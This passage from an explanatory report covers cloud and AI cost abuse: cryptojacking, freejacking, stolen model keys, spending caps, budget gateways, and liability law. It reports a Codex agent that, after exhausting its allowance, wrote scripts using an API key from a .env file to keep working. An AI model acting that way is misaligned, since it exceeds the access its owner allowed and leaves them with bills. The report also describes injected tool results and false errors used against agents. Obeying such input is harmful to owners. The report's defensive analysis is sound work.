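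Google thinks its safer default settings may have pushed attackers towards exploiting software flaws. Weak or missing passwords and keys accounted for 47.1% of break-ins to Google Cloud customers in the first half of 2025 and 27.2% in the second, while the share caused by software flaws rose from 2.9% to 44.5%.

### Quotas and who can raise them

A cloud quota limits how many processors an account can run at once, usually with a separate limit for each region. This caps how fast the account's owner can lose money, but not the total loss, which keeps growing until someone stops the machines.

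A thief can run up a large bill on quota the owner never uses. Suppose an account may run 100 processor cores in each of 20 regions, at 5 cents per core per hour, and the owner uses only one region. A thief who fills the other 19 costs the owner $95 an hour, or $2,280 a day. If the owner had reduced those 19 quotas to zero, the thief could have used only the spare cores in the remaining region.

Microsoft describes how intruders dealt with quotas on cloud computing. Those who could not raise a quota used up what was available across several regions. Those with enough access sometimes requested increases, up to a month before they started the machines. Requesting an increase was risky, because Microsoft reviews increases and some require a support ticket, but the request could look legitimate because it came from a real customer's account. The attacks Microsoft observed cost victims more than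 $300,000 in computing fees.

The intruder's preparation gives owners a chance to notice the attack. Early in a suspected case, Microsoft's investigators look for unexpected quota increases, graphics processors in an account that has never used them, and machines in unfamiliar regions. In one case, the intruder started all the machines within three hours, moving from region to region in a regular pattern. An alert would have had to reach someone with the authority to act within those hours.

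Microsoft recommends reducing unused quota and limiting the number of accounts that can create machines. The same advice applies to an agent with cloud credentials, which rarely needs permission to raise its own quota.

Cloud companies have also restricted mining itself. SiliconANGLE (2022) reports that Microsoft banned mining without its prior approval, as Google, Oracle and DigitalOcean already had. The ban won't deter a thief, but it allows a provider to treat any unapproved mining as suspicious. It hardly affects honest customers, since Microsoft says that anyone who pays for the computing loses money by mining in the cloud.

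### Mining on free build services

Many software companies use build services, which automatically compile and test a program whenever a programmer changes it. These services run whatever code the programmer supplies, and several have offered free computing time to attract users. Using that free time to mine cryptocurrency is called freejacking.

*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes a campaign that Sysdig named PURPLEURCHIN. The operators opened many free accounts and automated almost everything, including regularly switching between accounts. TechTarget reports more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy.

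HKCERT's *Massive cryptomining campaign abuses free tier cloud dev resources* reports Sysdig's estimate that each GitHub account caused $15 of damage a month and each of the other accounts $7 to $10. With TechTarget's numbers, the total is $21,000 to $29,000 a month. The coins were barely profitable, so Sysdig suspected a trial run, or an attempt to gain control of a small cryptocurrency by doing most of its mining.

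Build services responded to this kind of abuse in several ways:

| Response | What it makes harder | What it costs honest users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A project's maintainer approves builds from first-time contributors (GitHub, 2021) | Using another project's build time by submitting a change that contains a miner | Delays for newcomers and extra work for maintainers |
| New free users provide a payment card (GitLab, 2021) | Opening thousands of accounts | People without a card, such as some students, can't use the service |
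| Smaller free allowance (GitLab, 2020) | Earning much from each account | Small projects run out of build time or have to pay |
| No free plan (Heroku, 2022) | Free mining altogether | Everybody on the free plan has to pay or leave |

None of these companies seems to have published figures on how much mining the changes prevented. GitHub's approval rule would not have stopped PURPLEURCHIN, because the operators ran builds from their own accounts. Card checks may not have stopped it either, because the operation got around both CAPTCHA tests and card requirements, according to a summary of Morin's report. A smaller allowance is harder to evade. If GitLab's cut from 2,000 to 400 free minutes a month applied to every account, an attacker would need five times as many accounts to get the same computing time.

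Blocking one source of free computing can also send abusers to another. Google Cloud's 2021 snapshot describes a group that inflated YouTube view counts using free trials and start-up credits claimed for fake companies. When Google blocked them, they quickly switched to free projects on a Google training service.

### The Parks case

Charles O. Parks III also used accounts he had opened himself, but he ran up bills and didn't pay them. Between January and August 2021, he took more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*).

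Parks registered many accounts under different names and companies, one of them called MultiMillionaire LLC. He then persuaded the providers to give him more computing power. He told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed. When the providers asked about his unusual usage and unpaid bills, he put them off.

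The providers had limits and asked questions, but a quota review only works if the reviewer can check the customer's explanation. The providers also let Parks use the computers before he paid. Requiring payment in advance would have stopped him much sooner, though it would have inconvenienced real start-ups with little cash.

Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025, a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. He had stopped mining four years earlier, so the prosecution did not limit the providers' losses. The case may discourage others who use their real identity, as Parks did when he boasted about his income on YouTube.

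### Stolen processors and stolen models

A miner's return can vary widely. Parks cost the providers about $3.50 for every dollar he mined, compared with $53 for TeamTNT. He mined several currencies, including Ether, and the figure for the providers' losses is probably based on their normal prices.

Stolen model access can be worth more than cloud machines hijacked for mining, but only to someone who wants the answers or can find a buyer. The marketplace that Cohen and Fogel investigated advertised discounts of 40% to 60%. If its customers paid by use, $1,000 of model time on a victim's bill would bring in $400 to $600. Mining on cloud machines would have earned Parks at most $286 and TeamTNT $19 for the same bill. Sellers have to attract customers, collect payments and replace keys that stop working, while a miner only has to collect the coins. Sellers who offer unlimited use for a monthly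 fee also earn much less per dollar billed to the victim. Even so, the higher potential income helps explain why Google expects criminals to move from mining to LLMjacking.

Stolen model use is also harder to identify than mining, because AI customers pay to call language models, while almost no honest cloud customer has a reason to connect to a mining pool.

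## Which spending limits hold when an agent is hijacked?

An owner who can't recognise stolen model use can still limit what it costs. Six settings determine how much a hijacked agent can spend:

| Setting | What it does | What a hijacked agent can still spend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request limit | Refuses calls above a certain number per minute | Almost any amount, if each call is large |
| Token limit | Refuses calls above a certain number of tokens per minute | A steady amount per minute, for as long as the attack lasts |
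| Alert | Tells the owner when spending reaches a set amount | Whatever it spends before somebody reacts |
| Hard cap | Refuses calls once spending reaches a set amount | The cap, plus an overrun |
| Prepaid balance | Refuses calls once the owner's deposit runs out | The deposit, plus an overrun |
| Automatic top-up | Charges the owner's card to refill the deposit | The deposit and every refill |

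### Why counting requests fails

Suppose an owner limits an agent to 60 requests a minute. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a request with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens costs 0.16 cents. A request with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $1.60. An agent running constantly at the limit would spend $5.76 an hour if it sent only the small requests, or $5,760 an hour if it sent only the large ones.

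A token limit restricts spending much better than a request limit. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organisation on the lowest standard tier can send Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. The request limit alone would allow 4,000 of the large requests a minute, at a cost of $6,400, but the token limits allow only five, at a cost of $8.

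However, the input limit doesn't count text that the model reads from the cache. Fable 5.2 charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached text. If 4,000 requests a minute each reread 100,000 cached tokens, the rereading alone costs $80 a minute for 400 million tokens, ten times as much as those five large requests. In that case, the request limit caps the spending, so an owner needs both limits.

Neither limits total spending. At $8 a minute, an attacker can spend $480 in an hour and $11,520 in a day. Anthropic also has a "ramp limit", which restricts how quickly an organisation's use of a model can grow. It slows a sudden burst, but the limit rises with usage, so a patient attacker can increase spending gradually.

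### How much can an owner lose under a hard cap?

A hard cap can let through more than the amount the owner sets, because calls may still be running when the provider starts refusing new ones, and the meter may be behind. Let *C* be the cap, *F* the cost of the calls still running, *r* the rate of spending and *d* the delay before the meter reports it and the provider acts. The most the owner can lose in one billing period is about

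*C* + *F* + *r* × *d*.

METR's attacker spent about $20 a minute on average. At that rate, with a $100 cap, a ten-minute delay and 20 running calls that cost $1.60 each, the loss could reach $332. That is $100 up to the cap, $200 during the delay and $32 for the running calls.

Faster spending makes the delay much more expensive. Hale (2026) warns in *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* that unsupervised agents can run up huge costs. If an agent spent $50,000 an hour, the same ten minutes would cost about $8,300, and the $100 cap would hardly matter. Token limits that held spending to $8 a minute would reduce that cost to $80. The cap and the rate limit therefore limit different parts of the loss.

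The cap also resets each billing period, so a theft that begins just before the end of the month can use up two monthly caps in quick succession, and one that nobody notices for a year can use up twelve.

For a prepaid account, *C* is the deposit plus any automatic top-ups. Google's *Billing*, the guide to paying for its Gemini models, recommends automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, such as adding $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. These top-ups also let an attacker keep spending. An owner with a $100 balance who limits top-ups to $300 a month can lose $400 plus the overrun. Google shows the overrun as a negative balance and deducts it from the owner's next purchase.

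### A $600 limit and an $812 bill

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a developer posting as dev112 on OpenAI's forum describes an overrun that a spending limit didn't stop. That July, dev112 split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions, which ran on a ChatGPT subscription with instructions to keep working until they finished.

One session used up its subscription allowance. The developer reports that the session then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's models through the separately billed API, using a key from a .env file in its working folder. The developer had forbidden the sessions to use ChatGPT's website but had not mentioned the API, having never considered that an agent would use it.

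The scripts made 1,917 requests in one day and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. OpenAI automatically charged the developer's card three times, a total of $329.25. The account had a $600 monthly spending limit and alerts at 80% and 100%, but the July bill came to $812.47. The developer found the requests on the billing page. Codex's log didn't show them because the scripts ran as separate programs.

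OpenAI has changed what its limits do. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted the description of a new project limit, under which "subsequent API requests will be rejected" once a project exceeded it. Later, a user reported in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits only sent notifications. Another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI's description of a monthly budget as a "soft" threshold that didn't interrupt requests.

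OpenAI's *Spend limits* now describes both alerts and enforced limits. An owner enters a monthly amount and must turn on a separate setting to enforce it. The developer doesn't mention this setting in their post, but their limit clearly behaved like an alert.

A working $600 cap might not have stopped the agent either. Other use that month came to about $359. If less than $147 of that came before the incident, the agent's $453 would have fit under the cap, which would then have stopped the developer's own work later in the month.

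### 63 overruns in public bug reports

Similar accidents have happened with many kinds of agent software. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026. Khan chose popular open-source agent projects on GitHub that offered a budget setting or had a bug report about excessive costs, then searched their bug reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop".

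Khan kept 110 reports from 21 projects, out of 167 candidates. Users described an actual overrun in 63 of the 110. In most of the rest, maintainers acknowledged that a control was missing or users asked for one. A second person sorted the reports without seeing Khan's labels, and the two agreed about 89% of the time.

Khan's count shows that the same kind of failure recurs in software from different teams. It can't show what share of agents overspend, because Khan looked for projects with cost problems and didn't count the agents that ran without trouble. To reduce this selection bias, Khan also examined 20 popular projects without first checking them for cost problems, and found possible overruns or requests for budget controls in 12. But only one person sorted those reports, and a project with a single complaint counts as much as one with hundreds.

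The largest loss in the collection was about $2,150, much less than the losses from the biggest thefts of AI keys. In 27 of the 110 reports, the main problem was an agent that kept retrying. An attacker can also cause retries with false error messages.

Khan found no case in which a control stopped an overrun before anyone had paid for it. This is weak evidence that controls fail, since people rarely file bug reports about overruns that were stopped in time.

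### Reserving money before each call

Many budget tools add up the cost only after each call, so they always allow the call that crosses the limit. Others count steps and ignore money. Khan tested five existing tools of these two kinds on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. All five overspent in all 30 of their runs. In a separate test with a cap of about half a cent, a step counter overshot the cap by as much as 1,395%. That was only about 8 cents, but the same proportion of a $1,000 budget would be almost $14,000.

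Reserving the money in advance avoids this problem:

1. The software estimates the most a call could cost, from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the reply.
2. It subtracts that amount from the budget, or refuses the call if too little is left.
3. After the call, it returns whatever the call didn't use.

If no call costs more than its reservation, total spending can't exceed the budget. The terms *F* and *r* × *d* then disappear from the bound, because the software sets the money aside before each call begins.

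Reservation can still fail when several agents share a budget. Two agents may both check the balance before either subtracts from it, and each concludes there is enough. A lock prevents this by making the check and the subtraction a single step that only one agent can perform at a time.

Khan tested this with three agents running in parallel. Each call cost 0.023 cents, and the software estimated 0.031 cents:

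| Set-up | Budget | Agents that ran | Total spent | Runs over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared budget, no lock | 0.060 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock and reservation | 0.060 cents | 1 | 0.023 cents | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split into three equal parts | 0.060 cents | 0 | Nothing | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split into three equal parts | 0.100 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents | 0 of 30 |

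Khan set the model to give nearly the same output every time, so the 30 runs are closer to one repeated demonstration than to 30 independent tests. They show that the race can happen, but not how often it does in practice.

Khan's tool is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects a program that tries to spend the same budget twice. A correctly written lock in Python worked just as well, so Rust's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the protection.

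Cautious estimates can also block agents that the budget could cover. In the table, the budget of 0.060 cents could have paid for two agents, but the lock allowed only one because their estimates totaled 0.062 cents. The second agent could have run too if it had waited for the first to return its unused money.

Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost on average. In a trial with 40 tasks and a five-cent cap, the software refused 18 tasks although almost a fifth of the money remained unspent. Counting the tokens exactly before each call reduces the reservation to 1.0–1.1 times the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

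Providers charge for the hidden reasoning that some models do before they answer, and Khan warns that the maximum reply length may not limit it. If it doesn't, a call can cost more than its reservation. The owner can restrict reasoning through the provider's settings or reserve extra money for it. Khan reports that guesses at the extra amount were wrong by a factor of ten until somebody adjusted them.

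Khan doesn't present the tool as a defence against attackers. Someone who controls part of the prompt could write text that uses more tokens than the estimate allows. Reservation also works only for calls that go through it, and the scripts in the Codex case would have bypassed a budget inside Codex.

### A gateway that the agent can't bypass

Chen and colleagues deal with that last problem in *Bounded Autonomy* by making the agent send every call through a gateway, a separate program that holds the keys. The gateway reserves tokens for each call and checks the result before passing it on. If a connection breaks and it's unclear whether a call succeeded, the gateway keeps the reservation until the outcome is confirmed.

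The gateway keeps one ledger for the whole task:

total budget = tokens used + tokens reserved for running calls + tokens not yet spent.

Chen and colleagues set each subtask's budget near the top of the range that normal runs had needed. Their system, like the earned budgets that Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested, releases more tokens only after ordinary software has verified the agent's progress. It reserves 10% of the total budget for recovering interrupted subtasks and allows three recovery attempts per task.

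On 127 tasks without an attack, the controls had little effect. On Qwen3.8-Flash, the agent completed 76% of the tasks with or without them. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it completed 86% with them and 83% without. Token use changed by less than 2% on either model. When an attacker inserted the longest tool result, the controls cut DeepSeek's average use from about 720,000 tokens per task to 186,000, a reduction similar to Qwen's.

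The recovery reserve turned out to be essential. These are the shares of tasks that Qwen completed under attack, averaged over all attack strengths:

| Attack | With recovery | Without recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long text added up to four times | 58% | 21% |
| One very long tool result | 64% | 23% |
| False timeout errors | 55% | 31% |

Without recovery, the strict budget would have saved tokens but left most of the work unfinished. An attacker who knew about the recovery attempts might try to use them up, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

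The guarantee holds only if the gateway is secure and the model provider enforces the maximum reply length. If a call still exceeds its reservation, the gateway stops the task, but the owner already owes the money.

### What the providers offer

Most owners will rely on the limits their model provider offers. Google's include caps on Gemini use and a broader tool described in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers budgets that send alerts. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs*, which covers AWS's service for running AI models, warns that alerts alone don't stop spending.

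| Provider | Cap or alert | What it covers | Delay | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Either | Organisation or project | Some, but no figure given | The owner has to turn on enforcement; OpenAI also assigns each organisation a usage limit |
| Anthropic | Cap | Organisation or workspace | No figure given | Standard tiers have caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month; the owner can set lower ones |
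| Google (Gemini API) | Cap | Billing account or project | Up to about 10 minutes | Account caps start at $250 a month; project caps are optional |
| Google Cloud | Either | One service in one project | Some, but no figure given | The owner chooses between a cap and alerts only |
| AWS | Alert, unless the owner adds a control | Account or labelled group of uses | About an hour, or much less, for a control the owner builds | No hard cap |

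The dollar caps in the table apply to accounts, projects, workspaces or services, not individual keys. Google states that its keys have no billing settings. An owner can get nearly the same effect as a per-key cap by giving each agent its own project or workspace with a single key and a low cap. METR didn't have this option for the key it lost.

A spending limit on Anthropic's default workspace may not count some usage, including sessions of Managed Agents, which are agents that Anthropic hosts. The limit for the whole organisation counts those sessions. Anthropic also offers monthly limits for each member to companies on its Enterprise plan.

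The automatic caps can be much too high for a small owner. At the token limits on Anthropic's $200,000 tier, Fable 5.2 can cost $64 a minute, so an attacker could reach the cap in just over two days. Anthropic's largest customers, who are on custom terms, have no monthly cap.

Google's automatic caps can also rise during a theft. Google raises an account's cap from $250 to $2,000 once the account has paid $100 and three days have passed since its first payment. Spending counts towards this requirement, so an attacker's use could help raise the cap. Intruders in cloud accounts, by contrast, had to request a larger quota.

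Delays matter most for long-running work. Google warns that agent sessions and batch jobs may exceed a project's cap, and the owner pays the difference. Google Cloud suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit, but a small margin won't help if the agent spends hundreds of dollars during the delay. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* cites a developer whose reported charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, even after deleting all their keys.

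An owner can also disable a Google Cloud cap by accident. If they lift the cap to get a service working again but don't raise the amount, it won't take effect again that month. A hijacked agent they haven't found yet can then keep spending without that cap for the rest of the month.

On AWS, the owner has to do more to enforce a limit. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes a control that blocks individual users who exceed a budget. A version that reacts after about an hour costs about $3.50 a month, and one that reacts almost immediately costs $15.50. The faster version is worth the extra $12, because an attacker spending $20 a minute would spend $1,200 during an hour's delay.

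KodeKloud's *Cost Control and Security for AI Workloads on AWS* notes that AWS's standard record of who spent what arrives 24 to 48 hours after the spending. In August 2026, AWS (2026) extended its automatic alerts for unusual spending to other companies' models on Bedrock. These alerts need no setup, so they could help an owner who never created a budget. Somebody still has to stop the agent after an alert arrives.

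### What a cap can't do

A spending cap doesn't stop theft that stays below it. If an owner's normal use costs $350 a month and the cap is $600, a thief can take up to $250 every month without exceeding the cap. In an attack like LeechHijack, where each stolen task used about 6,000 tokens, $250 would pay for roughly 5,200 tasks at Fable 5.2's full input price. A lower cap reduces this loss but is more likely to interrupt the owner's own work in a busy month.

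Once an attacker has used up the budget, legitimate work stops too. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, an attacker spending $8 a minute would reach the $500 cap in just over an hour. All of the organisation's API use then pauses until the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit. Similarly, when a prepaid Gemini account's balance reaches zero, every key in every project on that account stops working, so one hijacked agent can shut down all the others.

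Caps can also stop work by mistake. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini user complained that Google had blocked their project for more than 15 hours, although the billing page showed they had spent only ¥9,089.

Smaller budgets limit both kinds of damage. An owner with $600 a month could set a daily limit of $20. A hijacked agent could then spend at most $20 a day, plus any overrun, and the other agents could start again the next morning. The provider caps in the table are monthly, so the owner would need their own gateway to enforce a daily limit. The owner would also have to raise the limit on busier days, after checking that the extra work is their own.

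## Who pays the bill?

A spending cap limits a loss, but somebody still has to pay for the usage it doesn't block. In February 2026, three developers in Mexico received a bill of $82,314.44 for Google's Gemini models after someone used their API key for two days. They normally spent about $180 a month. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that even a third of the bill could bankrupt their company.

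The developers deleted the key, turned off Gemini, contacted Google and complained to the FBI. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reports that Google's representative cited "shared responsibility", the principle that Google secures its infrastructure while customers protect their own keys and applications. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* took the reply to mean the charges would probably stand. Google had not reduced the bill by March 5, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), and neither side seems to have published an outcome since.

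It is also unclear how the thief got the key. Some commenters claimed the developers had put it on GitHub, which the developers dispute. One of the developers argued that Google should halt or verify charges when usage jumps this far. The thief spent about $1,700 an hour on average, so a pause at ten times the usual monthly bill would have come after about an hour and prevented roughly 98% of the loss. A successful product launch can cause a similar jump, so Google would sometimes interrupt an honest customer, but that customer could confirm the spending and continue.

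### What customers agree to

Under the big providers' terms, the customer bears the loss. AWS (2026) makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. AWS may suspend an account whose use could be fraudulent, but the clause doesn't require it to.

The same agreement generally limits each side's liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, but the limit doesn't cover the customer's duty to pay for usage. If a customer normally spends $180 a month, AWS would usually owe them at most about $2,160 for its own failures, while the customer's bill for a stolen key has no maximum.

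Google (2026) makes customers responsible for any use of their accounts and for the security of their passwords, "including any keys for Google APIs". OpenAI (2025) makes business customers responsible for all activities under their accounts and requires them to report unauthorised access promptly. The clause also appears in OpenAI's terms for US government customers (2026), so even a very large buyer is bound by it. Anthropic's consumer terms also make users responsible for all activity under their accounts.

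Paying by credit card probably doesn't protect the customer much. US law limits a cardholder's liability when somebody uses the card without permission, but someone who steals an API key doesn't use the card. The provider charges the card for a debt that the customer's contract covers. The customer can still ask the bank to reverse the charge, but the provider may then suspend the account and demand payment another way. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop describes trying this in June 2026, after Google charged $7,500 to a card within an hour and had another $6,500 pending.

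### Refunds at the provider's discretion

Providers refund some of these charges, but customers can't count on it. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer blames the charges on a key created for Google Maps in 2018, the kind that gained access to Gemini without its owner's knowledge. Google approved a full refund of $19,522.33 after almost three months, but had not yet processed it when the customer last wrote. Another customer got back $7,040 of a disputed $9,337, after Google's billing staff had first refused a refund and its security staff had confirmed someone had hijacked the account.

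Google's support staff told a customer that any use not directly caused by a Google error generally counts as "valid usage", even if the customer didn't intend it. The customer, who describes the case in *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, owed $6,909 after a thief sent more than a billion requests. Google's limits rejected 99% of them, so the whole bill came from the remaining 1%.

Even a customer who blames Google for a charge may not get a full refund. In *Following up on closed billing bug thread*, a developer attributed a charge of $8,367.11 to a fault in Google's system. Google refunded 90%, which it said was the maximum, and the developer was left to pay about $837.

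These reports come from customers posting on Google's forum, and people who get a quick refund have less reason to post there. A reader of Maruccia's article commented that Google had refunded them about $1,000 after they accidentally left a program running, and that the inquiry took about a day. Publicity may also help. A customer writes in *$6,982.53 unauthorized Gemini API charges, 12 days into Billing/Finance review* that similar cases moved forward once Google's staff joined the forum discussion. If so, an owner who never finds the forum may do worse than one who posts an identical claim there.

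Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (May 2026) describes customers who said that automated systems had raised their spending limits to as much as $100,000 during a theft, despite budget caps they had set. It is hard to argue that an owner should bear the whole loss when the provider removed the owner's protection. PPC Land reports that Google introduced spending caps for individual Gemini projects on March 16, about a month after the theft from the Mexican developers.

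### Who should bear the loss?

Economists usually argue that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist who studied bank fraud, gives an example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When American customers disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson writes that banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

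The same reasoning also works against protecting customers completely. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and reduces the chance of a loss *L* by *p*, and the owner would bear a share *s* of that loss. The owner saves money by taking the precaution only if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Restricting a key to one service might take $25 worth of a programmer's time and reduce the yearly chance of an $82,000 theft by one in a thousand. An owner who bears the whole loss gains $82 on average, so the work is worth doing. An owner who would lose at most $50 gains only five cents. (Thefts also cost owners time and interrupt their work, so even a fully insured owner has some reason to be careful.)

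The formula applies to the provider as well. If an automatic pause cost $1 million a year to run and prevented 1,000 thefts of $5,000 each, it would prevent $5 million in losses. A provider that collects full payment from customers for the stolen usage would gain nothing from the pause and would lose that revenue. In practice, the provider would gain something, because some victims can't pay and others leave.

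Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin, two American legal scholars, add two considerations in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987). One is who can best absorb the loss. An $82,000 bill can destroy a three-person company, but a large provider can spread it across all its customers. The other is the cost of deciding who was at fault. A fixed rule, such as a cap on the customer's loss, would avoid months of argument over whether a key was ever on GitHub.

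Providers have good reason to object to automatic refunds, because customers could use a model themselves and then report the key as stolen. Charles Parks, who mined cryptocurrency on computers he never paid for, lied to two cloud providers for months. Card issuers also face false reports of theft, but they can often check where the goods went. A model provider may have only a record of prompts that came through someone's proxy.

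### What cards and telephone fraud suggest

US law puts most of the loss from card fraud on the payment industry. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Card issuers therefore have a strong reason to watch for unusual purchases, and they can see patterns across millions of cards that no cardholder could. Little direct evidence shows whether the $50 limit made cardholders careless.

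A later change is a better test of whether liability affects security spending. Until October 2015, US card issuers usually paid when somebody used a counterfeit card in a shop. The card networks then moved the loss to the merchant if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. Many merchants bought new terminals, and Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at those merchants had fallen by about three quarters.

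But some of the fraud moved to remote payments. In-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018). Online shopping was also growing, so the new rule may not have caused the whole increase.

With telephone fraud, the loss usually fell on the customer. Many companies had switchboards that let employees dial in from outside, enter a code, and make calls at the company's expense. Thieves guessed the codes and did the same. In 1993, a federal court in Maryland ruled that the car-service chain Jiffy Lube had to pay AT&T for calls that outsiders had made through its switchboard. AT&T's terms made customers liable for calls from their equipment. AI providers' terms now similarly make customers liable for API requests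 made with their keys.

Customers who had to pay for fraudulent calls had a reason to secure their switchboards, but the fraud continued. In *Phone Hackers Dial and Redial to Steal Billions* (2014), Perlroth describes an architecture firm in Georgia that received a $166,000 phone bill for one weekend, as much as it would normally spend in 34 years. Thieves had used its phones to call premium-rate numbers and received a share of the charges.

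Perlroth also found that large phone companies had systems to detect such calls and often credited the victims, while some small ones lacked both the systems and the money for refunds. No rule required phone companies to refund anyone. By the early 1990s, the main long-distance companies were already selling programmes that monitored a customer's calls and limited the customer's share of a loss, but many customers had to pay extra for the monitoring.

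Nobody seems to have measured how much toll fraud there would have been under a rule that didn't make victims pay. But the continuing losses show that making victims pay isn't enough to stop it when they learn about the theft from the bill. The owner of a hijacked AI agent often finds out the same way.

### When the agent sends money

An agent's payment from a bank account or card comes under different law from a bill for tokens. If the payment counts as unauthorised, the usual rules are:

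| | Most a consumer normally loses | Business accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US credit cards | $50 | Generally the same, but a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to bear more |
| US debit cards and electronic transfers | $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of it, and $500 after that; more if they ignore a statement for 60 days | No consumer protection; the business usually bears a transfer that passed a reasonable security check |
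| European Union | €50, or everything after gross negligence | The contract can remove much of the protection |
| United Kingdom | £35, or everything after gross negligence | Very small businesses have the consumer's rights; others can agree to fewer |

In the US, carelessness alone doesn't increase a consumer's share of the loss from unauthorised debit card payments and electronic transfers. The official commentary on the rules gives the example of someone who writes their PIN on the card. An owner who lets an agent pay without asking for approval would therefore still be protected, as long as the payment counted as unauthorised.

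The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that gives the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If you lend your card to a relative who spends more than you allowed, you normally bear the loss.

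If a web page tricks a consumer's agent into sending $5,000 to a thief, the bank could argue that the consumer made the transfer, because software isn't a "person" under the Act and the agent is therefore a tool. It could also argue that the consumer gave access to the company that runs the agent, and that the company then exceeded its authority, like the relative with the card.

The consumer could reply that the thief used the agent as a tool to start the transfer, and that the consumer never gave the thief access and gained nothing from the payment. Describing a prompt injection this way seems more natural. The official commentary already treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or code by fraud, but the thief here never obtained a code, and no court seems to have settled the question for AI agents.

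The argument is weaker if the agent made a bad purchase without any injection, such as buying a fake software licence from a convincing website, because the owner had authorised it to buy things. A signed payment mandate would be good evidence of that consent. The owner might still recover the money through a card dispute over undelivered goods.

Business owners have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted for bank transfers, a business generally bears an unauthorised transfer if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Two cases show how much depends on that procedure:

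- Thieves used stolen login details to send about $589,000 from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine. The bank's system marked the payments as unusually risky, but nobody acted on the warnings. In 2012, an appeals court ruled that the bank's procedure wasn't commercially reasonable.
- Choice Escrow, a company in Missouri, lost $440,000 in a similar theft. It had declined its bank's offer to require a second employee's approval for each transfer. In 2014, another appeals court left the loss with the company.

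A business that gives an agent its login details and turns off human approval looks more like Choice Escrow. The bank would receive a valid login from the usual computer and might have no reason to question it.

In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank has to refund an unauthorised payment, normally by the end of the next business day. A record that somebody used the right card or code doesn't by itself prove consent. An owner could argue that they consented to the agent buying groceries but not to it sending money to a stranger. The bank could answer that running an agent with no spending limit was gross negligence. EU law also gives a consumer eight weeks to reclaim a payment that a merchant started, if the consumer never agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. This could help an owner who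 approved a purchase in advance without setting a maximum price.

Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund many people, up to £85,000 each, when a fraudster tricks them into making a bank transfer themselves. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money. The rule was written for cases where the fraudster deceives the customer. If the fraudster deceives only the customer's software, the customer may have to argue instead that the payment was unauthorised.

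Some existing law therefore applies to a hijacked agent. Contract law has also dealt with automated buyers for decades. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows software to make a contract for its owner without a person reviewing it. It is unclear how the existing definitions apply to hijacked agents. Cryptocurrency is the largest gap, because a transfer from a wallet that the owner controls often involves no bank that could refund it.

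### Could somebody else be liable?

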